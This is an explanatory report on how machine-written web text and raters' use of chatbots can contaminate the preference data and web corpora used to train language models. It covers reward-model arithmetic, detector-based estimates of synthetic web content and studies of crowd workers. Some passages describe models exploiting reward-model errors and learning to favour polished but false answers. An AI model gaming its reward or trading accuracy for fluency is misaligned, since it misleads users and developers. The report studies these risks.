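# How the spread of synthetic media affects the human feedback and web data used to train AI models

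## How models learn from human text and human ratings

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human text, most of it from the web, and from human feedback, meaning people's judgements about which of a model's answers are better. Generative models now also write articles, answer questions and make pictures. Their output may get into training data of either kind and make later models worse.

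Suppose a rater, a person whose job is to judge model answers, sees the question "Does water drain the other way round in the southern hemisphere?" and two replies. Answer A says in two sentences that it doesn't, because the shape of the sink and the leftover motion of the water decide the direction, and the Earth's rotation is too weak to matter. Answer B explains the Coriolis effect in four tidy paragraphs, notes correctly that storms spin in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, and concludes that sinks do the same. B is wrong, but it reads better than A and half of it is true, so the rater, who has only a few minutes for the task, picks B.

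A short record then enters the training data, containing the question and both answers, with B marked as chosen and A as rejected. It looks the same as a record of a sound judgement. One such record among tens of thousands does little harm, and errors that fall equally on all kinds of answer (random label noise) partly cancel out. The problem would be more serious if many raters preferred the polished answer whenever the truth was hard to check. Their errors would all favour polish, and the model would be trained on this systematic label bias as if it were a real human preference.

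### From web text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting each token from the ones before it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text data, including text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI also used material that crawlers gathered from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) on Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl and the company's own crawling from March 2024 to July 2026. Both companies therefore collected pages long after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave the public a tool for generating text.

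Outsiders know little more than this about what such a pretraining corpus contains. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5*, a review of Anthropic's summary, notes that Common Crawl is the only individual dataset the summary describes.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model with no further training. When given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009, much as a badly scraped web page might.

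In fine-tuning on written examples, developers show the model questions paired with good answers, and it learns to reply in that form, still by predicting the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, whose training recipe ChatGPT later followed. Contractors wrote example answers, and the fine-tuning set covered about 13,000 prompts (the text a user gives the model). People write a much smaller share of such examples today. Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert uses as a reference case, learned from about a million examples, most of them generated by other models.

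Imitation gives the model one acceptable answer at a time, without showing what makes one answer better than another. For many requests, nobody can write a rule for that either, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. So the developer has the model produce several answers to the same prompt and asks raters to choose among them. The records of these choices are called preference data.

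For InstructGPT, each rater ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Other projects show raters two answers and a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice of A or B before training on it. Raters often disagree, so an odd choice does not stand out as an error. Those who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which the researchers considered quite high for such a complex task.

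Lambert adds that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better in the rater's view than the alternatives shown. If both answers about the sink had been false, the rater would still have had to choose one, and the record would have looked the same.

### What a reward model learns from a choice

Raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how highly raters would score a given answer to a prompt. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs the score as a single number.

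The standard way to link scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

When the scores are equal, the exponential term is 1 and the chance is one half. If A scores 1.39 points more than B, the term exp(-1.39) is about 0.25, and 1/1.25 gives 0.8, so the reward model predicts that 80% of raters will prefer A. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 5.39 and 4 give the same result as 1.39 and 0. Ouyang and colleagues describe this difference as the log odds of the preference. An 80% preference means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39.

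Fitting infers the scores from the raters' choices. For each record, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose the model scores A 1.39 higher than B, and so gives A a probability of 0.8. The penalty is then 0.22 if the rater chose A and 1.61 if the rater chose B. Each record changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the option the rater rejected, so a choice of B narrows the gap four times as much as a choice of A widens it (0.8 against 0.2). If four raters in five choose A, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 1.39.

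The same arithmetic applies when raters are wrong. If only two in five pick the true answer about the sink, the gap settles at about -0.41, and the false answer scores higher. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only to the extent that raters prefer true answers.

A reward model is trained on most prompts only once, and it has to learn which features of a text go with being chosen so that it can score answers to questions no rater has looked at. This ability to generalize makes it useful, but it also makes systematic bias a concern. A reward model could in principle learn that raters prefer answers with four tidy paragraphs, and then favor that format in answers about medicine or law as readily as in answers about plumbing.

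The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Collecting preference data, fitting the reward model and this last stage together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts without human labels in this stage, with the reward model's scores entirely replacing human ratings.

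The score only approximates what people want, so a model trained too hard to raise it can produce answers that score well but are not good. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its fine-tuned starting point. The penalty limits how much the model can exploit the reward model's errors, but it does not correct them. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the chosen and rejected answers, so any wrong choices affect the language model directly.

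### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and selected them with a screening test. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and developers usually buy it from specialist vendors, in weekly batches and under detailed written instructions. Because the vendor recruits and manages the raters, the developer may see little of their work process directly.

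Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company uses crowd workers from data work platforms. Their tasks include "preference selection" (choosing between answers), safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Cox (2026) found in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that hundreds of OpenAI contractors work on prompts from real ChatGPT users. A contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several generated answers. Under one instruction guide, answers should be accurate and also "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so these raters have to consider both style and truth.

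Some tasks call for expertise. According to OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, experienced professionals helped create data on real-world knowledge work, although the summary does not specify how much of their work was rating.

Ordinary users also give feedback when they pick the better of two chatbot answers shown side by side or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Anthropic says it may train on chats that users report through such buttons, and OpenAI says it may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT unless users opt out. Lambert points out that some applications use people's choices only to compare models with one another, not to train them.

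Human choices now steer only part of the process. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model when its final answer passes an automatic check or its code passes tests. Elsewhere, AI judges now check answers against written principles or checklists. Lambert acknowledges that the developers of the latest models do not disclose how they balance human and AI preference data, so it is hard to say how much damage a given number of bad human ratings could do. Lambert thinks leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that they still rely on it.

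### Where synthetic media can enter

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that a generative model has produced or substantially changed. They include an article that a chatbot drafted from a one-line request and a human draft that a chatbot completely rewrote, but not a human draft in which a chatbot only corrected the spelling. Synthetic media that consist only of text are usually called synthetic text.

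Developers deliberately use plenty of synthetic text in training. Raters compare answers written by models, and developers also add generated examples. OpenAI, for example, lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. In these cases the developer knows what the material is and can select it. The concern here is synthetic media that appear where the developer expects a human contribution, or that influence that contribution. This could happen in the rater's tools, the rater's judgement, the rater's sources or the pretraining corpus. It is a hypothesis that synthetic media do harm in any of these four places, and each needs a separate test.

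A rater's tools matter when the rater uses a chatbot to do the work. Someone paid by the task could paste in both answers about the sink, ask which is better and submit the reply. The developer would then be paying for human judgement but getting a chatbot's output. This need not make the data worse, since a good chatbot may pick the better answer more reliably than the rater would. The harm depends on how many raters do this and whether the chatbot's choices differ from those of careful humans in a consistent direction.

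Raters who work unaided can still misjudge an answer, as in the opening example. Here the answer itself is the synthetic text. Generative models write fluently whether or not they have the facts right, so good prose may be a poor guide to the quality of the content. The hypothesis is that raters reward fluency, confidence or length at the expense of accuracy, often enough for a reward model to learn the pattern. One reason to doubt this is that raters can have expert knowledge, time to check answers and instructions to do so.

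A conscientious rater who doubts answer B will search the web, and may find a page of articles repeating the myth about sinks, some of them written by models that learned it from earlier pages. The rater then picks the false answer despite following the instructions. This is the problem of a polluted information environment, in which much of what people read on the web, in the news and in search results is synthetic, unreliable or both. But such myths circulated long before language models did, so a fair test has to establish what synthetic media add. It also has to look for opposite effects, such as raters who grow suspicious of everything they find and reject true answers too.

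Text can enter a model's pretraining data without any human rating it. Web crawlers collect machine-written articles along with human writing, and the next model learns to predict both. At small scale, this might only add a few errors to a very large body of text. The larger fear is model collapse, a loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones. How serious that is depends first on how much machine-written text the web contains and how much of it gets past developers' filters before training.

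## How much of the web is machine-written

Few web pages are labeled as human- or machine-written, so researchers estimate the amount of synthetic text with detectors, which are programs that predict from the text alone whether a model wrote it. Recent estimates range from 10% to about 35% of web pages. They differ mainly because the researchers counted different pages and handled the detectors' mistakes differently.

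### How detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers, which developers train to tell human text from machine text using examples whose origin they know. Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram Labs, is a small language model trained this way. It scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (fully machine-written), and researchers choose the score at which they flag a text.

Binoculars, another free detector, needs no labelled examples. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the tokens in a text. Models favour likely words, so their output usually has low perplexity, but so does simple or formulaic human writing. Binoculars therefore divides the perplexity by a baseline that measures how badly one language model's predictions match a second model's on the same text. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The method can fail on text that models have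 memorised. In *DeGenTWeb*, a study of websites that consist mostly of machine-written text, He and Govindan (2026) found that their Binoculars-based system wrongly flagged a site hosting the Bible, which often appears in models' training data.

### From flagged pages to machine-written pages

Two numbers describe how well a detector performs. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The share of pages flagged in a sample mixes correct flags with false alarms:

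flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 - true share) × (1 - specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity - 1)/(sensitivity + specificity - 1)

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 12% of pages. The true share of machine-written pages is then (0.12 + 0.99 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 - 1), or 0.11/0.79, which is about 14%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, about 139 would be machine-written, and the detector would flag 111 of them. It would also flag about 9 of the 861 human-written pages, for a total of 120, or 12%.

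The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the two error rates. If specificity is 95.5% instead of 99%, flagging the same 12% of pages implies a true share of about 10%. If specificity stays at 99% but sensitivity is only 36%, the implied share is about 31%.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the detector Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection. On web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any synthetic text, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. The detector caught 72% of fully machine-written English texts in one benchmark, but only 36% of those in a collection covering other languages.

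### The share of all pages

Visokay and colleagues designed their study around this problem. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026, and ran Open Pangram on all of them and Binoculars on those with English text. The 30 snapshots from before 2022 served as a control, in which they treated nearly every flag as a false alarm. To check this assumption, they ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the control pages, and it flagged two. They then estimated the error rates and the true machine-written share together, using a statistical model in which the false-alarm rate could vary with a page's language, length and type of site.

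In August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Synthetic text is less common on well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. They estimate that 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, contain machine-written or machine-edited text. The figure is 27.5% in the bottom tier, which includes a German hair salon and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two lowest tiers hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth in synthetic text since late 2021. A developer who favours well-linked sites would therefore collect less synthetic text, but still a good deal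 of it.

There is little doubt that machine-written text has become more common, but the uncertainty about its exact share is wider than the published range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The increase in flagged pages after 2022 could reflect more synthetic text or more false alarms, perhaps because people have picked up chatbots' phrasing, and the data cannot fully separate these explanations. The researchers assumed that the detectors' accuracy changed once, after the control period. Variations on that assumption gave 22.3% to 24.2%. In a smaller pilot, they let specificity drift gradually instead, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Binoculars offers little independent support, since it flagged only 8–13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged.

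Two months earlier, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center. They sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Open Pangram flagged 10% of the sampled pages in the July 2026 snapshot. Across all samples from 2026, it flagged about one in ten .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and only around 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

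### Why one study found 10% and the other 24%

Pew and Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and the same main detector. Their samples were a month apart, and growth of 8 points a year would add less than a point in that time. The gap is wider when only English pages are compared. Pew looked only at English pages and found 10%, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for pages that are only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

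Much of the difference probably comes from pages with hardly any text. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which removes login screens and bare navigation pages. 58% of the pages in the archive met this minimum. Pew doesn't mention such a minimum in its published method. If the 58% also holds for English pages, and the short pages contain no synthetic text, then 33% of the longer pages is 19% of all English pages.

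Pew also reported the raw share of pages flagged, without correcting for machine-written pages that the detector missed. A detector that caught 72% of that 19% would flag about 14%. This agrees with Visokay and colleagues, who calculate that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13–19% of all English pages without the length rule and main-text extraction. Pew's 10% lies below this range, not inside it as they state, so at least three percentage points remain unexplained.

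Differences in how the teams ran the detector may account for the rest. According to the methodology published with its study, the Pew Research Center gave Open Pangram the whole body text of each page, while Visokay and colleagues first tried to strip out menus and other repeated material. Human-written menus and footers could lower a page's score. Pew also flagged pages that scored 0.2 or higher, a threshold chosen to match the results of a commercial Pangram detector. At that threshold, the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with the 4.5% that Visokay and colleagues found on English-only pages. A stricter threshold usually misses more machine-written pages too. Neither team measured how much each of these choices matters.

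Pew's 10% is thus best read as a cautious count of flagged pages among all English pages, including nearly empty ones. The 24% is an estimate of the true share among pages with a reasonable amount of text, in all languages. It is more relevant to pretraining, because nearly empty pages such as login screens are of little use to developers. But it describes a single snapshot, and a corpus that pools crawls from many years would contain a smaller share before any filtering, because crawls from before 2022 contain almost no synthetic text.

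### The share of new pages

Most estimates above 30% refer to recently published pages. Leaving out old pages raises the share because new crawls still include pages from, for example, 2015, which ChatGPT cannot have written unless somebody has since replaced the text. In Pew's sample from July 2026, Open Pangram flagged about 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

That figure covers only the 10–15% of pages that have a machine-readable date, and the Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random sample. If they were typical, about a quarter of all pages would have to date from after ChatGPT's release for the 10% and 35% figures to be consistent.

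For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) drew monthly samples of web pages from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025. They took the oldest stored copy of each page, which roughly indicates when the page first appeared. They kept English pages with at least one paragraph of 100 words or more and ran the longest paragraph through Pangram v3, a commercial detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as machine-written or written with a model's help.

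The match with Pew's 35% is partly a coincidence, because Dolezal and colleagues measured what was new in the first half of 2025, while Pew's figure covers everything dated from the end of 2022 to July 2026. Neither team corrected the detector's output. Pangram v3 made no errors on texts of more than 50 words when Dolezal and colleagues tested it, but they used only 20 human-written and 20 machine-written texts for each range of lengths.

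The estimates also share a weakness because all three teams relied mainly on detectors from one company. He and Govindan provide a useful check because they used a different detector, Binoculars. They looked for whole sites that are mostly machine-written, scoring 15 pages per site and judging the site by the spread of the scores, so occasional mistakes on single pages matter less. Their method wrongly flagged about 0.12% of sites collected in 2014, before modern language models.

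Of 117,069 sites that Common Crawl archived between 2020 and July 2026, He and Govindan classified 7.3% as mostly machine-written. The share was 2.0% among sites first archived in the second half of 2022 and 25.0% among those first archived in the first half of 2025. This measure is stricter than counting single pages, since a site with a few machine-written articles does not qualify, so the high figures for new pages are unlikely to be an artifact of Pangram's detectors.

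The share then fell to 20.9% for sites first archived in early 2026. He and Govindan suspect that their method misses text from newer models, and their tests support this. The method recognised none of the 67 sites they made in September 2026 with the latest version of Wix, a commercial website builder, and it also missed the sites they generated with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector did recognise the new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, against about $300 with Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore present their figures as lower bounds. They also found machine-written sites among Bing's search results, so raters who look things up may come across them.

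Profit is one reason for the growth. About 80% of the mostly machine-written sites were clearly meant to make money, such as by selling a service or showing advertisements, compared with 60% of other sites. One group of 18 sites shared one advertising account. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and together they had published over 290,000 posts under the names of invented authors.

### What the machine-written pages are like

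The effect on training depends on what these pages contain as well as how many there are. Dolezal and colleagues used a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Pairs of machine-written or machine-assisted pages scored 0.070 on average, 33% higher than the 0.053 for pairs of other pages. Both scores are low, so most pages in either group had little in common, but the synthetic ones covered a narrower range. They were also more cheerful in tone. A program rated their positive sentiment at 0.70 on average, against 0.34 for the rest.

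If machine-written sites are more often commercial, as He and Govindan found, some of the similarity and good cheer could come from sales copy rather than from the models' way of writing. Either way, a model trained on these pages would learn from less varied text.

The results on accuracy were more reassuring. A language model picked out up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online looked for evidence for or against them. The share of claims they judged false did not rise in the months with more synthetic text. The correlation was slightly negative, at -0.19, and could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers also found no significant loss of variety in writing style. Even so, three quarters of the US adults they surveyed believed that the spread of synthetic text was exposing them to more false information.

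This is weak evidence that machine-written pages are as accurate as human ones. Dolezal and colleagues compared a few dozen monthly averages rather than the error rates of machine-written and human pages, so their test could easily miss a modest difference. They also did not count a claim as false when the checkers found too little evidence about it. The study does make a sudden, large rise in errors by mid-2025 look unlikely.

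### Images, music and video

No comparable survey of the whole web exists for other media, and Dolezal and colleagues call for one. Most of the evidence comes from single platforms. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined the top 30 results for searches on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. About 25% of the TikTok results contained synthetic images or video, compared with 4.9% on Instagram, and more than 80% of this material looked photorealistic. These results come from particular searches and may differ a lot from the average post.

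AI-generated music can be common among uploads but rare in what people hear. Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer announced in July 2026 that AI-generated tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads for the first time, but only a small share of listening. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026), an interview with the company's chief executive, gives the number as 90,000 songs a day. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), written for Deezer, reports that by October the service had detected more than 42 million such tracks and excluded them from recommendations, which is probably one reason few people hear them. A developer who collected tracks at random from new uploads would therefore get far more synthetic music than one who collected what people listen to.

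For video, there are only counts of how much the generators produce. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up figures that six providers publish and gets a minimum of 6.2 billion videos a year. Grok Imagine accounts for about 3.8 billion. The researchers also monitored two other services themselves, Sora and HeyGen, and found a combined rate of about 133 million a year. Some of these videos are private, so the totals cannot show what share of online video is synthetic.

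## Raters who use language models to do their work

Some people paid to improve AI models have a chatbot do the work for them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that multiple contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for this. The report draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, whose projects can involve more than ten thousand people. One said "tons" had been caught. Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

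Some contractors review other contractors' work, partly to spot AI use. According to one of the documents, these reviewers may not use detectors such as GPTZero, because the tools are unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. Instead, they look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and work finished very quickly, and they are supposed to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell a suspect what gave them away, since that would make the next attempt harder to spot.

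Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI training. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit contractors from using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment.

This is good evidence that the practice exists and that companies punish it, but it doesn't show how common it is. Three anonymous people can't see what ten thousand colleagues do, and they hear about those who were caught, some of whom may be innocent because reviewers go largely by style. It is also unclear how many of the dismissed contractors used a chatbot to choose between answers and how many used it to write comments. Apart from speed, the signs that reviewers look for appear only in written text, so a contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a few minutes and clicks on "A" shows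 none of them.

Earlier reports describe the same problem. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal Scale AI documents obtained by Inc. magazine. Scale AI is a data company that also helped OpenAI find raters for InstructGPT. According to the documents, contributors to a project for Google submitted gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes" between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had removed spam before anything reached customers.

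Low pay and time pressure often give raters a motive to use language models. In a survey of data workers by CWA, a US union, the median wage was $15 an hour, and more than half of the workers with a set time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

A rater can use a language model to write text, such as a critique or an example answer, to choose between two answers, or to suggest a label that the rater looks at and accepts. Preference data consist of choices, but most of the research has measured how often people use a model to write text.

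### When the model writes the text

The first well-known estimate of how many raters use language models covered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. The sample included only 44 workers, according to the news summary *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets*.

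A larger team repeated the task a few weeks later with 161 workers on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, trained a classifier on two sets of summaries, one that people had written before chatbots were common and one from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. For each new summary, the classifier gave a probability that a model had written it. The researchers turned these probabilities into a share in three ways:

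| Method | Estimated share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count summaries with a probability above 50% | 33.3% | 25.9–40.1% |
| Calibrate the probabilities and average them | 35.2% | 29.8–40.6% |
| Correct the count for the classifier's error rates | 35.4% | 27.8–43.0% |

All three rows depend on the same classifier, so their agreement does little to confirm them. Records of the workers' copying and pasting provide a better check, because the classifier did not use them. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had pasted text and only 9% of the others.

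The researchers then tested ways to reduce language model use among 720 more workers. They asked some workers not to use a model, and made it harder for some by showing the abstract as an image or blocking copying and pasting. An estimated 27.6% of workers used a model when there were no restrictions, compared with 15.9% when they got a direct request and an image. Asking them to summarise the abstract "in your own words" made no significant difference. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable. Of 31 who had left strong traces, such as text from ChatGPT's interface, only 11 admitted it.

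These figures are probably at the high end for Prolific, because the team chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a model. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave participants a more ordinary task in the summer of 2025, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which amounted to 8% of participants on Prolific (4 of 50) and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Two fifths of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some of those accounts may have belonged to coordinated groups.

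Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk brought the estimate down to at least 27.5%, but about 29% of the participants now gave answers that were unrelated to the question or just said "yes" or "no". A developer who stops raters from using a chatbot may therefore get careless human work instead.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text responses from online workers, 44 had seen responses that they believed a language model had written. This figure counts researchers who suspected at least one case, so it can't be compared with the share of responses in the studies above. It could be too high, since people who worry about the problem are more likely to answer a survey about it, or too low, since convincing model-written responses go unnoticed.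 Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

The 44 researchers relied mostly on the same signs as OpenAI's reviewers, namely style and unusual speed. Just over half discarded the suspect responses. Six kept them without special treatment, which can leave synthetic text in a dataset that people believe is human-written.

### When the model makes the choice

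People who use a chatbot to write their long survey answers may still answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Xu and Malkin's survey included a simple multiple-choice reading question that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered correctly. Only 67.4% of the participants flagged for AI use got it right, compared with 90.9% of the rest. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of the flagged participants let a model write the long answers and clicked through the other questions without much attention. If so, a high rate of synthetic text is weak evidence of how many multiple-choice answers came from a model.

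Chat logs provide the closest thing to a direct measurement. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the times of the chats with the workers' 712,930 submissions to studies between December 2022 and February 2026. They then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer in the overlapping chats. Its classifications matched a human reader's on 88 of 100 test submissions.

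ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%, and this share did not grow over the three years. About 53% of these submissions involved a choice, a rating or some other answer of a fixed form. That is roughly 3,700, or one in 190 of all submissions. Even fewer must have resembled preference ratings, since the fixed answers also included things like calculated numbers.

One percent is far below the third that Veselovsky and colleagues found, but both figures can be correct, because summarising abstracts tempts people to use a chatbot, while most studies on Prolific do not. The 1% figure may still be too low. Three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose logs the researchers did not have. Only about a quarter of eligible workers donated their ChatGPT histories, and people with something to hide may have been less willing to. The figure could also be too high for workers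 in general, since weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than the average worker does.

Just 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Such concentration matters for preference data because rating teams can be small. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, so one contractor who delegated every rating to a chatbot could have supplied 2–3% of the ratings, all reflecting that chatbot's tendencies.

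The study covers Prolific tasks of all kinds and gives no separate figure for ratings that train AI models. The rate for those ratings could be higher, because workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, and expert rating is often both. It could also be lower, because Mercor's contractors risk their jobs by using AI, while Prolific's customers hardly ever punished it. They approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, about the same as for the others. Where the instructions had clearly banned AI, they approved all 60 of the assisted submissions they ruled on. No published study measures how often professional raters let a model choose, so the rate in the preference data of leading developers is unknown.

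Raters' use of language models is probably hard to measure from the outside. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) note that AI-text detectors are unsuitable for multiple-choice labels because they need text to analyze. The researchers therefore look for statistical patterns across raters' answers instead.

### When the model suggests and the rater accepts

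A project may also allow its raters to see a model's opinion. The guideline for human raters on *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, included passages on using language models and web search. The team removed the passages on language models when it gave the guideline to AI judges. The rater still makes the final decision in such a set-up, and many developers would consider the data human-checked.

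Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much checking takes place. They preregistered their experiment, meaning that they published their hypotheses in advance, and collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 raters. In the main part, raters read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic and vaccination. For each quote, they chose the themes that applied from a list of 20, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five raters judged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

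One group of raters worked without help. Three other groups saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlights already on the screen. The majority decisions of the group without help overlapped with GPT-4's suggestions by 40%. The overlap was 81–87% in the groups that saw the suggestions, including the group told that the suggestions came from AI.

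The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Unaided raters found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in only 4 quotes, which made it the rarest reason for deciding about vaccination. When raters saw GPT-4's suggestions, they found it in 19 quotes, which tied it for the second most common reason.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save the raters any time. Raters took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Raters with suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on test questions with a clear answer.

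The experiment also shows how such labels can distort a test of the model itself. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that appear in the reference labels and the share of the reference labels that the model found. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided raters and 0.79 against those of raters who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, and only the human labels differed. The score of Llama 3.1, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when raters saw its own suggestions.

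The experiment shows that five people who each approve a model's suggestion have not given five separate opinions. It does not show that the raters got worse, because the themes are a matter of interpretation and there was no expert answer key. GPT-4 may sometimes have pointed out a theme that tired readers had missed. The raters were also not experts, and picking themes is different from comparing two answers.

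### What the developer loses

How much it matters that raters use language models depends on why the developer asked people for feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons. Raters can extend the developer's judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. They can provide evidence about something the developer does not know. Or they can have authority, meaning that their views should count because they represent the people the model will affect.

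For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the raters' instructions, answered their questions about difficult cases and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A chatbot that follows the instructions well might be an acceptable substitute for a rater in that case. It is a poor substitute if the developer wanted evidence from people or wanted to give the public a say.

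Using several raters helps because they make different mistakes. Suppose five raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 84% of the time. If all five instead secretly ask the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time and gives them all the same reply, each rating is more reliable, but the majority is right only 80% of the time because the five votes are copies of one answer. The developer would also see perfect agreement and might take it as a sign of quality. Real raters share some errors, such as a weakness for polished prose, so a human panel gains less than this calculation suggests. But the chatbot's errors are likely to recur on every similar question, which biases the labels systematically instead of adding random noise.

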